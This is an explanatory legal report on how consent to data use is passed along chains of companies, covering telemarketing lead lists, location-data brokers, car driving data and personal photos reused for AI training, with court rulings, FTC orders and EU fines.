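The Bank A and Bank B example is very hard to answer, and it is enough to defeat a rule with no exceptions. But the court gave its precedents too much weight. In *Gorss Motels*, the hotels had signed a franchise contract with a company they knew, expressly agreeing to hear about purchases from its affiliates. In *Fober*, a patient had let her health plan use her details for quality improvement, and the call she complained of asked about the quality of her care. The FCC pointed out in its brief that the recipients in both cases were dealing with someone they had chosen, about the matter at hand. The judges cited the cases as examples of broad consent and did not address this difference.

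The Eleventh Circuit held that the FCC could not declare in advance that a visitor to a quote site never consents to every company listed behind a link. The court left that question to be argued case by case, so its ruling does not endorse partner lists, though telemarketers sometimes treat it as if it did.

### The attempt to save the rule

The FCC had itself postponed the rule earlier that day, just before the court ruled, according to Morrison Foerster's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FCC's TCPA One-to-One Consent Rule*. A new administration had taken office four days earlier. The National Consumers League and four small business owners concluded that the Commission would not defend its own rule and asked to join the case in its place. On 10 March they asked the full Eleventh Circuit to rehear the case, with the support of 28 state attorneys general.

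In the National Consumer Law Center's *Consumer, Privacy Groups Request Full Court Rehearing in 11th Circuit Decision*, consumer and privacy groups argued that the panel had used the wrong standard of review. *Loper Bright* gives them some support. The Supreme Court said there that Congress may give an agency discretion, in which case a court should identify the limits of that discretion and check that the agency reasoned properly within them. If "implement" gives the FCC that kind of discretion, choosing how a person must express consent seems a natural use of it. The panel would probably answer that no grant of discretion lets an agency contradict the statute's own words, and the FCC had not claimed otherwise.

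No court ruled on that argument. On 22 April 2025 the Eleventh Circuit refused to let the groups intervene because they had applied too late, and it dismissed the rehearing request as moot. The FCC said the same month that it would not contest the decision, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FCC's Final Rule on Consent Kills One-to-One Consent Requirement* (2025). The vacatur became final on 30 April, and by the end of August the older definition was back in the printed regulations.

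The ruling removes the rule nationwide, because the coalition had challenged the FCC's order directly. The restored definition still requires an agreement that "clearly authorizes the seller". The FCC said in 2023 that it was only making an existing requirement unmistakable. A person in Maria's position can still argue that "the seller" means a company she could have identified.

### *Bradford* and spoken consent

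The Eleventh Circuit noted that the 2012 requirement of written consent was not before it. But its reasoning threatened that requirement too, because Congress had not required consent to be in writing or limited to one seller at a time. Thirteen months later, another appeals court rejected the written-consent requirement.

Radley Bradford wrote his mobile number on a pest-control company's service agreement in case it "needed to get in contact". The company called him with recorded messages about renewal inspections, and he booked the inspections and renewed four times. He sued, arguing that the calls were marketing and so required his written consent. In *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control of TX, Incorporated* (2026), decided on 25 February, the Fifth Circuit held that spoken consent is enough whether or not the calls were marketing, so it did not need to decide that question.

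The judges took the meaning of express consent from the 1990 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary*, published the year before the TCPA, which defined it as consent given "either viva voce or in writing". They could set aside the FCC's contrary regulation because the Supreme Court had ruled in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* in June 2025 that trial courts may reject FCC readings of the TCPA. Pierce Atwood's *FCC 'Deletes' TCPA Regulations Following Supreme Court and Eleventh Circuit Rulings* notes that this opens three decades of FCC orders to new challenges.

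The same dictionary entry describes express consent as unequivocal and as "requiring no inference or implication". Bradford gave his phone number on a form and expected appointment reminders. The judges concluded that he had also consented to renewal marketing because he had not limited the number's use, had stayed silent and had renewed. That looks a lot like the kind of inference the definition rules out. Bradford did argue that handing over a number is only implied consent, but the court held that he had forfeited the point by raising it late and that it was wrong anyway.

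The decision binds federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. It left the regulation on the books, so Inside Global Tech's *Fifth Circuit Effectively Nullifies FCC Prior Express Written Consent Requirement* (2026) calls its reach limited. Other courts may adopt the reasoning, as a federal trial court in Maryland soon did in *Bradley v. Dentalplans.com*, which Mintz's *Bradford and Bradley* (2026) discusses.

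Bradford's case is a poor precedent for lead buyers on its facts, because he had a contract with the company whose calls he complained about and nobody had sold his number. But it indirectly affects whether consent must name a company. Where a court sets aside the FCC's definition of written consent, no remaining text mentions a seller, and the debt firm that called Maria no longer has to produce a signed agreement covering itself. The firm could try to rely on something she said on the phone to another caller. It would still have to meet the dictionary definition of express consent, though, and the link from "marketing partners" to a particular debt firm rests almost entirely on inference.

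### What still restricts the callers

Maria has more protection if her number is on the National Do Not Call Registry. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Eleventh Circuit Re-Opens TCPA Lead Generator Loophole* (2025) stresses that the court left the Registry's rules in place. Those rules cover sales calls from live agents as well as machines. Under the FCC's regulations, a company that relies on permission to call a registered number must show a signed written agreement between the consumer and that seller, in which she agrees to be contacted by "this seller". This is close to one-to-one consent for registered numbers, although since *McLaughlin* a judge may read the statute differently.

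In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit held in *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services*, a class action over calls and texts advertising home sleep tests, that a text message is not a "telephone call" under the provision that lets individuals sue over do-not-call violations. The decision gives companies that text nationally only limited relief, according to WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026), because it binds only courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. It also leaves in place state laws that expressly cover texts and the TCPA's separate limits on automatic diallers.

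The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule, which requires a written agreement for recorded sales calls, also remains in force. The FCC described that rule in a 2024 document as requiring one-to-one consent. Telemarketers' lawyers dispute this, and Steptoe's *A Cornucopia of Post-Thanksgiving Telemarketing Updates* argues that the FTC has long tolerated forms covering several sellers if they carry proper disclosures.

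### Medicare: a separate choice for each company

A rule much like the one the FCC lost in court is in force for private Medicare plan leads. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs health cover for Americans over 65, adopted it in April 2024, and it applied from 1 October that year. It governs "third-party marketing organizations", the agents, brokers and lead generators paid to find customers for these plans. One such organisation may pass a beneficiary's personal data to another only with her prior express written consent. The disclosure must list each organisation that will receive the data and let her accept or refuse each one.

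Unlike the FCC's rule, the CMS rule controls the sharing of the data itself, so a broker who bought a lead without valid consent cannot fix the problem by dialling by hand. The CMS rule is also narrower, since it protects only people whose data a marketer collected to sell them a Medicare plan. CMS enforces it mainly through the insurers, which are responsible for the marketers they use, so a beneficiary has no obvious way to sue under it.

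Brokers challenged the 2024 rules in a Texas federal court. In July 2024 the judge suspended the limits on brokers' pay but declined to suspend the consent requirement. CMS has a stronger legal basis than the FCC had, because Congress authorised it to set marketing standards for plans that contract with Medicare. It therefore did not need to claim that the word "consent" had always meant consent to one company at a time. CMS revises its marketing rules almost every year, so a reviewer should read the text that was in force when the site collected the lead.

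### GDPR: named recipients, with fewer boxes

Under the GDPR, a consent form has to name companies because consent must be informed. The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory passages that accompany the articles, state that a person must at least know who the controller is, meaning the organisation that decides how and why to use the data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, advised in its 2020 guidelines on consent that the form should also name all other controllers that intend to rely on the original consent.

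European law requires separate agreement for separate purposes, such as getting insurance quotes and receiving unrelated advertising, but not a separate box for every company. France's regulator, the CNIL, lets a form link to its partner list if the list is too long to display, as long as the list is complete and up to date. Under its rules, the consent covers only the partners on the list, and they may not pass it to partners of their own without asking the person again, a limit that American law lacks.

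The CNIL has fined both ends of the trade:

| Company | Role | Date | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagadamedia | Ran competition and product-test sites and sold the entrants' data | December 2023 | €75,000 |
| Foriou | Bought prospects' details to sell loyalty cards by phone | January 2024 | €310,000 |
| Hubside.Store | Bought prospects' details for calls and texts | April 2024 | €525,000 |
| Solocal Marketing Services | Bought prospects' details, advertised to them and passed data on to its clients | May 2025 | €900,000 |

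In the cases against buyers, the CNIL objected to their suppliers' forms. A large bright button accepted marketing, while a small link that blended into the text let people enter the competition without accepting. The buyers replied that their contracts obliged suppliers to collect valid consent, but the CNIL held that buyers also had to check. The decisions are strong evidence that a European buyer is responsible for a form it did not write. Because they concerned misleading design and missing checks, they are only weak evidence of how the CNIL would treat a buyer whose sole fault was that its name was missing from a list.

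France has since tightened the rules for phone calls. A June 2025 law requires companies, from 11 August 2026, to get a person's consent before making unsolicited sales calls, even when a live agent makes them.

### One click on a page with 8,663 partners

Suppose Maria presses a single button to get her quotes, and a link next to it leads to the longest partner list in the Vekaria study, which has 8,663 names. Both a car insurer and the debt firm are on the list, and each later calls her mobile with a recorded message.

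| Rule | The car insurer | The debt firm |
|---|---|---|
| Vacated FCC rule | No consent | No consent |
| Present US law | Probably consent, if the wording was conspicuous | Doubtful, and it depends on the court |
| Medicare rule, if the page sold Medicare plans and the first caller were a plan broker | No consent to the sharing | Unclear |
| GDPR | Doubtful | No consent |

Under the vacated rule, the page would have needed a separate consent box for each company it named. Consent for the debt firm would have been invalid even if the firm had its own box, because debt consolidation is unrelated to car insurance.

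The outcome is in real doubt only under present American law. The debt firm can point to a signature, a conspicuous disclosure, its own name on the list and *Gorss Motels*. Maria can answer that she clicked a button for quotes, that reading the list at one name a second would have taken her two hours and 24 minutes, and that nobody clearly and unmistakably agrees to something on those terms. Hers ought to be the better argument, and it is stronger if her number is on the Do Not Call Registry. A judge who starts from the principle that people are bound by what they sign may still disagree. The car insurer has an easier case because Maria had asked for what it was selling.

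The Medicare rule is simple to apply to the broker, since the consumer had no chance to refuse any single company. The debt firm is a harder case because the rule restricts sharing with "another" Medicare marketing organisation, and a debt firm is not one. CMS could read the rule as forbidding the sale altogether, while the seller could read it as not covering the sale.

If Maria lived in Lyon, the link to the names might be acceptable. The single button would not be, because it combined her request for quotes with consent to advertising for unrelated products. The debt firm would also have to tell her where it got her data, in its first message at the latest. The car insurer could give her the quote she asked for without relying on consent. But a recorded sales call needs consent under separate EU rules, and the insurer would have to show that it had examined the form.

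All of this assumes that both companies were on the list when she pressed the button. A company added the following week has no consent under the vacated rule, the Medicare rule or the GDPR. In the United States today, it would need a court willing to read "marketing partners" as including companies that were not yet partners, and a dated copy of the list that does not show it was added later.

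## How apps and data brokers pass consent along

Maria could open the partner list, however long, with one tap, but companies usually share location data without providing a list. Suppose she installs a photo-editing app that asks for her location so it can offer her discounts when she visits certain shops. She taps "Allow". A company whose name has never been on her screen then receives her location several times a day, and everyone who buys the data from that company relies on the same tap as her consent.

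Maria is fictional, but the app is real. Clym's *Court case on InMarket Media* reprints the FTC's 2024 complaint against InMarket, a Texas advertising company whose code ran inside the app.

### From the prompt to the buyer

App developers usually include ready-made packages from other companies, known as software development kits or SDKs, and some of these collect data for the company that made them. InMarket gave developers a share of its advertising revenue for including its code. X-Mode, a Virginia data broker, offered them income for each phone on which its code was allowed to collect location data. Each company got its code into more than 300 apps. The apps containing X-Mode's code included games, fitness trackers and religious apps. People had downloaded the apps containing InMarket's code onto more than 390 million devices since 2017.

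Apple's and Google's systems withhold a phone's location from an app until the user agrees to a prompt, which includes the developer's explanation of the request. Once the user agrees, the code embedded in the app gets the location too. InMarket's code sent the company's servers the phone's latitude and longitude, the time, and a device identifier, as often as every few seconds while the phone was moving. Brokers usually file such records under the mobile advertising identifier, which the operating system assigns to each phone so that advertisers can recognise it. The identifier contains no name, but a phone's location at night generally reveals its owner's address.

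Brokers can also get location data without embedding code in an app. Duke University's Data Brokerage Research Project (2023) describes server-to-server transfers, in which the app's developer collects the data itself and sends it to the broker from its own servers. Almost nobody outside the two companies can see these transfers, and they let brokers avoid app-store limits on embedded code.

Advertising auctions are a third source. When an app has space for an advert, an exchange sends details of the phone, sometimes including its exact position, to companies that might bid. Losing bidders also see these details, as they do with the "ping" for an insurance lead. Mobilewalla, a broker in Georgia, estimated that about 60% of its consumer data between January 2018 and June 2020 came from these auctions, although the exchanges' terms forbade bidders to keep it.

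The broker then sells raw location records, or lists of phones grouped by the places they have visited. Its customers include advertisers, investors and other brokers, who may resell the data. Venntel, a subsidiary of the broker Gravy Analytics, sells only to public-sector customers such as government contractors. These buyers have no reason to see the prompt.

### Promises all the way down

A buyer who asks about consent will get a contract in which the supplier promises that the data complies with the law. The supplier has a similar promise from the broker it bought from, and the broker has one from the app's developer. Even when no agreement in the chain is missing, each promise depends on the one before it, and the first depends on a consent screen that perhaps nobody except the user has ever looked at.

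According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Mobilewalla, Inc*, Mobilewalla's contracts required suppliers to comply with applicable law but not to obtain consent. From 2020, suppliers had to certify each year that they had consent, but Mobilewalla had no procedure for checking whether the certificates were true. It sent new suppliers a questionnaire and checked what three to five of their apps told users, though some suppliers drew on thousands of apps. It made this check only once, before signing, although apps often change their notices.

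Five apps with clean notices are weak evidence about the rest of a supplier's apps. If Mobilewalla had picked its five apps at random, all five would still pass about one time in twenty even if 45% of the supplier's apps were failing to tell their users. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% with the same confidence would take 59 randomly chosen apps without a single failure, which one person could check in a few days.

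One potential customer read the notices in some of the apps that supplied data to Mobilewalla, found one that did not list Mobilewalla among the recipients, and asked the broker to have the app correct its notice. A Mobilewalla employee wrote that if the client wanted "specific consents" for Americans, "This deal is dead." The sale fell through. Mobilewalla kept using the app's data and did not raise the matter with its supplier.

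InMarket's app developers, by contrast, did not know enough to tell users how their data would be used. Their contract required them to obey the law and keep a privacy policy, but the FTC alleged that InMarket never told them it would combine their users' movements with data it had bought elsewhere, draw conclusions about those users for marketing, and keep the location records for up to five years. A developer could promise in good faith to get informed consent and still be unable to do so.

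Clym's *Court case on X-Mode Social*, a reprint of the FTC's complaint, describes how X-Mode wrote sample notices for developers to use in their apps. One told users that third parties would receive their location for "ad personalization and location-based analytics". None mentioned that X-Mode also sold the data to government contractors for national security purposes. Developers displayed these incomplete notices and promised X-Mode that users had consented, and X-Mode relied on that promise. X-Mode also tracked the wording that apps actually used, knew that some of it was deficient, and kept using the data.

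Contracts also failed to control where the data went next. X-Mode barred some customers from reselling its records, but at least two resold them anyway, and X-Mode could not identify who had received them.

It is hard to imagine a notice that would have covered what some customers did with the data. Mobilewalla drew virtual boundaries around the homes of a group of nurses so that a client could recruit them for a competitor. It tried to track where union organisers travelled, and it estimated the race of people who had protested over the death of George Floyd partly from the places of worship where their phones had been. When a client asked about particular phones, Mobilewalla passed on data from "Grindr iOS" and "My Mixtapez iOS", two of the apps to which people had granted location access.

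### What the FTC alleged, and what its orders require

Four of the FTC's location data cases are largely about consent that someone else was supposed to have obtained. In each, the company settled without admitting the allegations, under a 20-year order that is still in force in late 2026.

| Company | Where the data came from | What the FTC alleged about consent | Order final |
|---|---|---|---|
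| X-Mode and its successor Outlogic | Embedded code, its own apps, other brokers | Notices left out sales to government contractors, and it used data from apps whose notices it knew were deficient | April 2024 |
| InMarket | Embedded code, its own apps | Prompts mentioned shopping points and reminders but not advertising profiles, and it did not check other companies' apps | April 2024 |
| Gravy Analytics and Venntel | Other data suppliers | They relied mainly on contracts with suppliers | January 2025 |
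| Mobilewalla | Advertising auctions, other brokers | It checked a handful of apps out of thousands, and only once | January 2025 |

All four complaints treat the failure to check as the broker's own unfair practice, separate from whatever the app did wrong. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* for Gravy Analytics and its *X-Mode Social, Inc.; Public Comment* (2024) both state that "contractual provisions, without additional safeguards, are insufficient to protect consumers' privacy". The French regulator took a similar position when it fined companies that had relied on their suppliers' promises when buying prospects' details.

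The orders require each company to run a supplier assessment programme. X-Mode, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla must assess a supplier within 30 days of signing a data-sharing agreement, keep records of its answers, and stop using location data for which people did not consent. Mobilewalla must repeat the assessment every year. X-Mode and Gravy Analytics may not collect or use location data without a record of consent obtained beforehand, and they may not collect or use it from people who have opted out of targeted advertising. The opt-out rule responds to an allegation that for about two years X-Mode received the flags Android attached to phones whose owners had refused personalised adverts, and in many cases sold their data for such adverts anyway. InMarket may no longer sell or license precise location data, and it must run a similar programme for apps that contain its code, as DataGuidance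 notes.

How much this will change depends on what an assessment involves, and the final Mobilewalla order leaves room for a weak one. Mobilewalla's programme must be "designed to confirm" that people gave "affirmative express consent" where that is feasible. Otherwise it need only confirm that they specifically consented to the collection, use and sharing of their location. The order does not require Mobilewalla to open the apps, so a more detailed questionnaire might satisfy it on paper. That would be risky for Mobilewalla, which must also stop using any data that turns out to lack consent.

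The definition of affirmative express consent requires a stricter notice than any Maria saw. The notice must be hard to miss and separate from any privacy policy or terms of service. It must state what information the company will collect and why, and link to a way to withdraw consent and to a document describing the types of organisation that will receive the data. The document does not have to name Mobilewalla. Maria can ask Mobilewalla who has received her location in the past year, but she would first have to know that the company exists.

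Republican and Democratic commissioners agreed on the duty to check consent, which makes it more likely to last. The FTC's *Mobilewalla, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2024) includes their separate statements. Lina Khan, then the chair, wrote that many disclosures were so broad that consent to them was "effectively meaningless". Andrew Ferguson, a Republican who has since become chairman, wrote that brokers who buy sensitive data cannot escape liability "by turning a blind eye" to the strong possibility that people had not consented.

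The commissioners disagreed over what a broker may do once it has consent. The majority charged Mobilewalla with unfairness for sorting people by characteristics such as pregnancy and religion, and its order bans most uses of data about visits to clinics, churches and other sensitive places, whether or not the person agreed. Ferguson objected that section 5 restricts how companies obtain data, not the conclusions they draw from it. He reasoned that a private investigator may watch a man walk into a church, infer his religion and sell the inference to a client. Melissa Holyoak, the other Republican, dissented from the whole case and argued that some people benefit from being categorised, such as a pregnant woman who sees adverts for prenatal care.

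The investigator comparison has an obvious weakness, since an investigator follows one person at considerable expense, while Mobilewalla claimed to collect 50 billion signals a day. But Ferguson's view is less favourable to brokers than it sounds. He thought collecting, using or selling conclusions drawn from a person's data should require the same consent as doing so with the data itself. Maria agreed to shop discounts, so on either view a broker does not have her consent to sell advertisers the conclusion that she is probably pregnant.

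No court has decided whether failing to check a supplier is an unfair practice, because all four companies settled. Only Kochava litigated, fighting the FTC from 2022 until it settled in May 2026. The closest a court came was in 2023, when a federal judge in Idaho accepted that an invasion of privacy can count as an injury under the FTC Act without proof of further harm. PPC Land's *FTC closes Kochava location data case with strict consent rules* reports that the company's data subsidiary must also set up a supplier assessment programme within 90 days, and that the defendants may keep old location data in identifiable form only if they can produce records of consent. For a buyer, the orders are therefore a good guide to what the FTC expects, but a much less certain guide to what a judge would require.

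### Driving data

Cars generate the same kind of record, with more immediate consequences for the driver. In January 2025 the FTC accused General Motors and its OnStar subsidiary of collecting drivers' precise locations, as often as every three seconds, and details of their hard braking and speeding. Many had enrolled in Smart Driver, a feature the company presented as a way to assess their own driving. General Motors sold the data to consumer reporting agencies, whose reports insurers used to set premiums and refuse cover.

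The fault the FTC alleged was in General Motors' own enrolment screens, so this chain could fail without a careless intermediary. The FTC's order became final in January 2026. It bars the company from giving location and driving-behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, the company must also obtain drivers' affirmative express consent before it collects or shares data from their cars, with exceptions for purposes such as emergencies.

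In January 2025 the Texas attorney general sued the insurer Allstate and its subsidiary Arity over driving data collected through phone apps. The state alleged that Arity paid developers to put its code into apps such as Life360, which families use to see where their members are, and GasBuddy, which finds cheap petrol. It also claimed that Arity had compiled driving records on more than 45 million Americans, used them in Allstate's own pricing and sold them to other insurers. Allstate responded that Arity collects data only after people consent, in a simple and transparent way that complies with the law.

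If Texas is right about the facts, Allstate's defence depends on what someone looking for cheap petrol thought the location prompt was for. The data may not describe the phone owner's driving. Texas pointed out that phones also travel with passengers, so a reckless taxi driver could spoil a passenger's record. Maria agreed that car insurers could have her phone number, but she would probably be surprised to learn that one of them already had two years of braking data attributed to her.

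### "Opted in" as a sales claim

In 2023 Cox Media Group, an American broadcaster and marketing company, began selling small businesses a service called Active Listening. Cox told them that the service picked up conversations through phones, televisions and smart speakers, used AI to spot people talking about a product, and sent those people adverts. Cox wrote on its website, "Creepy? Sure. Great for marketing? Definitely."

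When some customers asked whether this was legal, Cox replied that people had opted in. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation*, Cox cited the terms that everyone has to accept when they download an app or set up a device, which it said included access to the microphone.

These claims were false. The service used no voice data, and Cox was reselling email lists that it had bought from data brokers, at a large markup. Customers had paid to reach people in their own area, but the people on the lists were spread across the country. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of MindSift LLC*, Cox's supplier drafted answers for sceptical customers. It told Cox that all its data came from users who had "explicitly opted in", and that Google or Facebook would "validate" this when they matched the addresses to accounts. A match shows that an address belongs to an account holder,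 not that the account holder agreed to let anyone listen to her at home.

The FTC announced proposed settlements in May 2026 and made them final on 26 August. Cox pays $880,000, and MindSift and a related firm, 1010 Digital Works, pay $25,000 each. The FTC said that clicking through mandatory terms of service is not "opt-in consent" for such an invasive service. It also said that if Active Listening had worked as advertised, collecting the voice data without adequate consent would itself have broken the law.

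That statement is useful but narrower than it looks, because the FTC charged Cox with deceiving advertisers. The money therefore goes to the small businesses that bought the service, and the people on the email lists get nothing. The complaint does not address whether those people had ever agreed to be on the lists. Frankfurt Kurnit's lawyers call the consent element "incidental but instructive" in Technology Law's *The FTC's "Active Listening" Settlements* (2026), and conclude that more invasive collection needs more specific consent. The Mobilewalla order is consistent with this conclusion, since it requires a notice separate from the terms of service.

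Cox said in its defence that it had "relied on marketing materials provided to us by a third-party vendor", as The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026) reports. Brokers make the same defence about apps, but Cox still ended up under an FTC order. The final orders require all three companies to keep any evidence that contradicts their claims about consent for five years after they last make those claims, according to PPC Land (2026).

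### What broker registration discloses

Vermont, California, Texas and Oregon require data brokers to register with the state, which at least lets people find out that a company exists. Vermont also asks brokers whether they vet their buyers. A bill in Congress, the SECURE Data Act, would create a national register.

California requires the most disclosure from data brokers. Since the start of 2026, brokers registering there have had to disclose whether, in the past year, they sold consumers' data to, or shared it with, a developer of generative AI, a foreign actor, the federal government, another state's government or law enforcement. The register also determines which companies must obey requests sent through the state's deletion platform.

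The AI question is the first of its kind, and a "yes" is useful because it gives regulators and journalists a place to start. But brokers report this themselves, and a yes-or-no answer does not show which developer bought the data, what the data was, or what the people it describes had agreed to. A "no" is even less informative, because a broker can truthfully answer no if it sells to a second broker that sells to an AI company. A platform that licenses its own users' posts is generally outside the system because it deals with those users directly and so is not a data broker.

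### The brokers' case

Brokers have three arguments, and only one of them looks weak at first. The first is that users were told. They saw a prompt and pressed "Allow" when they could have refused, and the privacy policy mentioned advertising. Free apps also have to earn money, and Ferguson accepted that users often give only their personal data in exchange for an app. Brokers could then argue that people who enjoy the app have struck a bargain.

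The Duke researchers counter with a 2019 Pew survey in which 9% of Americans said they always read a privacy policy before agreeing, and a 2008 estimate that reading the policies for every service a person uses would take 244 hours a year. InMarket's shopping app is stronger evidence against the brokers' argument. Its prompt told people that the app wanted their location "to award you extra points for walking into stores". This was true, but it left out why the data was valuable. NYU's *How “Location, Location, Location” Can Lead to “Enforcement, Enforcement, Enforcement”*, a guide to the case, concludes that consent to one use without an explanation of the others "is no consent at all".

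A better argument is that companies commonly rely on warranties in their contracts with suppliers. A supermarket, for example, does not inspect every farm. A warranty lets the buyer sue the supplier, which gives the supplier a reason to comply with the contract. A small buyer could not check every version of every app.

A warranty moves the cost of missing consent from one company to another but does not supply the consent. If the supplier lied, the buyer may recover its money while Maria's movements stay in the database. A supermarket also spot-checks, and it would stop buying from a farm it knew was selling bad meat. X-Mode did not do this with its apps.

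Location data has benefits, but most of them do not depend on knowing which phone went where. The data helps researchers study traffic and health, helps shops decide where to open, and funds free apps. Holyoak thought that keeping data longer might improve predictions and so serve consumers better, and she complained that the FTC had not weighed this. Mobilewalla, which disputed many of the allegations, described its products as "valuable insights" in a statement quoted by AdExchanger's *Reflecting on the FTC's latest settlements with sellers of sensitive location data*. These benefits are real in some cases, and the FTC's analysis of them was thin. But a traffic planner can work from counts, and Ferguson noted that anonymised data keeps its value for advertising and analytics. That leaves little to justify selling data that can identify people.

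### Questions for a supplier

A buyer cannot trace every record to its source, but it can find out in one call whether its supplier has ever tried to. The supplier should back up its answers with documents.

- Which apps, cars or websites did this data come from? A supplier that can only give a total, such as "570 different data sources" in Cox's pitch, does not know whose consent it is selling.
- How did the data leave the phone? Embedded code and server transfers can be legitimate. Data that a losing bidder copied from advertising auctions should end the conversation.
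- What did the user see on the day, and who wrote it? Ask for the prompt and any screen before it. If the supplier drafted the notice, compare it with the supplier's own customer list.
- Does that wording cover what we intend to do? Consent to "ad personalization" will not stretch to setting insurance premiums, recruiting nurses or training a model.
- What have you told the developer about your use of the data, and about ours? A developer who does not know cannot have told anybody.
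- How many apps did you check last year, how did you choose them, and how many failed? A supplier with thousands of apps and no failures has probably not been looking.
- What did you do about the failures? The right answer includes deleting data. X-Mode's answer would have been that it kept a list.
- What happens to people who opt out, and how quickly does their choice reach us?

A buyer can pick ten records at random and ask the supplier for evidence of consent for each. If the supplier offers a copy of its contract instead, the buyer knows that the supplier is relying on promises that consent was given, and can no longer claim that it did not know.

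## When personal photos, posts and records become AI training data

A telemarketer needs Maria's phone number, and a location broker needs her phone's identifier, so each keeps a record that she could in principle ask about. An AI developer seldom needs to know who each person is. It needs a few million photographs or ten years of posts, and after training it can keep the model and put the collection in storage. This makes Maria hard to find in the chain of companies, and it lets each company assume that another one asked for her permission.

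### OkCupid and Clarifai

In September 2014 Matthew Zeiler, founder of the image-recognition company Clarifai, emailed Maxwell Krohn, a co-founder of the dating site OkCupid. Zeiler had just realised that OkCupid must have a "HUGE amount of awesome data", according to court documents quoted in The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. OkCupid's founders had personally invested in Clarifai, which gave them a reason to help.

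OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million user photos, along with demographic and location data. According to the FTC's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *OkCupid gave nearly 3 million user photos to a facial recognition startup*, OkCupid's president and chief technology officer both helped with the transfer. The companies signed no agreement, and OkCupid set no limits on what Clarifai could do with the photos. Clarifai paid nothing and did no work in return. OkCupid did not tell its users or let them refuse.

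In its privacy policy at the time, OkCupid promised to share personal information only as the policy described, or after telling people and letting them opt out. The policy allowed sharing where the law required it, and with service providers, business partners and other companies in the same group. The FTC alleged that Clarifai was none of these.

That is a clear breach, but it would have been less clear if the two companies had signed even a one-page contract. OkCupid could then have argued that Clarifai was one of its "business partners", which is a loose phrase, although its users would have known no more than they did. A deception case compares what a company did with what it promised, so a vaguer promise is harder to break.

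The New York Times reported in 2019 that Clarifai had used pictures from OkCupid. Executives at OkCupid and its owner, Match, drafted a statement that the FTC says obscured what had happened, and OkCupid told worried users that any suggestion it had released their information was false. The FTC opened an investigation and had to go to court to make OkCupid hand over documents. The agency announced a settlement on 30 March 2026, in which the companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

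The proposed order carries no fine, because section 5 of the FTC Act does not let the agency impose one for this type of violation. According to the FTC, the order permanently bars OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting what data they collect and share, why they do so, and what their privacy controls do. The companies must also report to the agency and keep records, but they do not have to tell the people in the photographs. Those terms also do not stop OkCupid from sharing users' pictures with an AI company if its policy describes the sharing accurately.

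Clarifai was not a defendant. It certified to the FTC on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the photos, and on 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, that it had also deleted any models trained on them and had not passed the data on. Trahan called this a step in the right direction and criticised the FTC for settling for less. The deletion came more than eleven years after the email. Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models, and its certificate cannot show whether anything built using them is still running.

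The outcome is lenient compared with the FTC's cases against location brokers, in which the agency treated a failure to check suppliers as an unfair practice in itself. Clarifai asked for the photographs itself and received them without a contract. On the facts in the complaint, a duty to check would have applied to Clarifai at least as strongly as to Mobilewalla.

### Face images that nobody handed over

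Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, copied billions of pictures directly from social media, online profiles and photography websites. It sold police forces a tool that matches a face to the pages where it appears. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, use Clearview as an example of collection that gives people no notice and no chance to refuse. Clearview had never dealt with the people in the pictures, so there is no consent chain to examine.

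In the United States, people whose photographs Clearview had scraped sued under several laws, including the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires a company to get a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face. Clearview could not afford a large immediate payment, so after mediation in 2023 the parties agreed that the class would take a stake in the company instead, as Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy Class Settlement* (2026) explains. The class members' compensation would have depended on how well Clearview did.

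The Seventh Circuit vacated the approval of that settlement on 13 July 2026. According to Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, the court objected that the nationwide class and the state subclasses had no separate representatives. Illinois residents can claim fixed damages under their state's law, so they had good reason to want the small settlement divided differently. The ruling concerns who may settle and does not decide whether scraping public photographs needs consent.

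The Italian, French and Greek data protection authorities each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and maintains that EU law does not apply to it.

IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset is a harder case because IBM had a licence and a good purpose. In January 2019 the company released about a million face photographs, annotated with facial measurements and estimates of age and sex. Researchers had shown that commercial face-analysis software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men, and IBM wanted to give researchers more varied data. The photographs came from a collection of 100 million Flickr items that Yahoo, then Flickr's owner, had published in 2014. All were under Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse a work on stated conditions.

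Two months later NBC News contacted photographers whose pictures were in the set. Neither they nor the people in the pictures had known about this. IBM offered to remove pictures on request, but it had published no list of them, so photographers could not easily find out which ones to ask about.

### Posting as permission

Someone who leaves a photograph public when she could have restricted it has decided that strangers may look at it. She does not get to choose which strangers see it or stop them learning from it. Search engines have copied public pages for thirty years without asking, and many people who post are glad to be found. Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis took a similar view in the 1890 article that founded American privacy law, which Pistilli and Trevelin quote. They wrote that the right to privacy "ceases upon the publication of the facts by the individual".

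The argument works for looking, and for copying that helps people look. But Clearview measured faces so that its customers could find a stranger's name from a photo of their face. If Maria posts a holiday picture on an open account, she shows what she looks like to people who have already found her page. She has not agreed to let a Clearview customer with a snapshot of her on a train learn who she is. On Nissenbaum's account, identifying her this way is wrong even though the picture was public. Illinois law draws roughly the same line because it focuses on the scan, and courts have allowed claims over scans made from ordinary photographs.

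The person who posts is often not the person in the picture, as with the photograph Maria's sister uploaded. Upload dates also matter, because people posted the Flickr pictures between 2004 and 2014, when few of them could have foreseen a stranger's software measuring the distance between their eyes.

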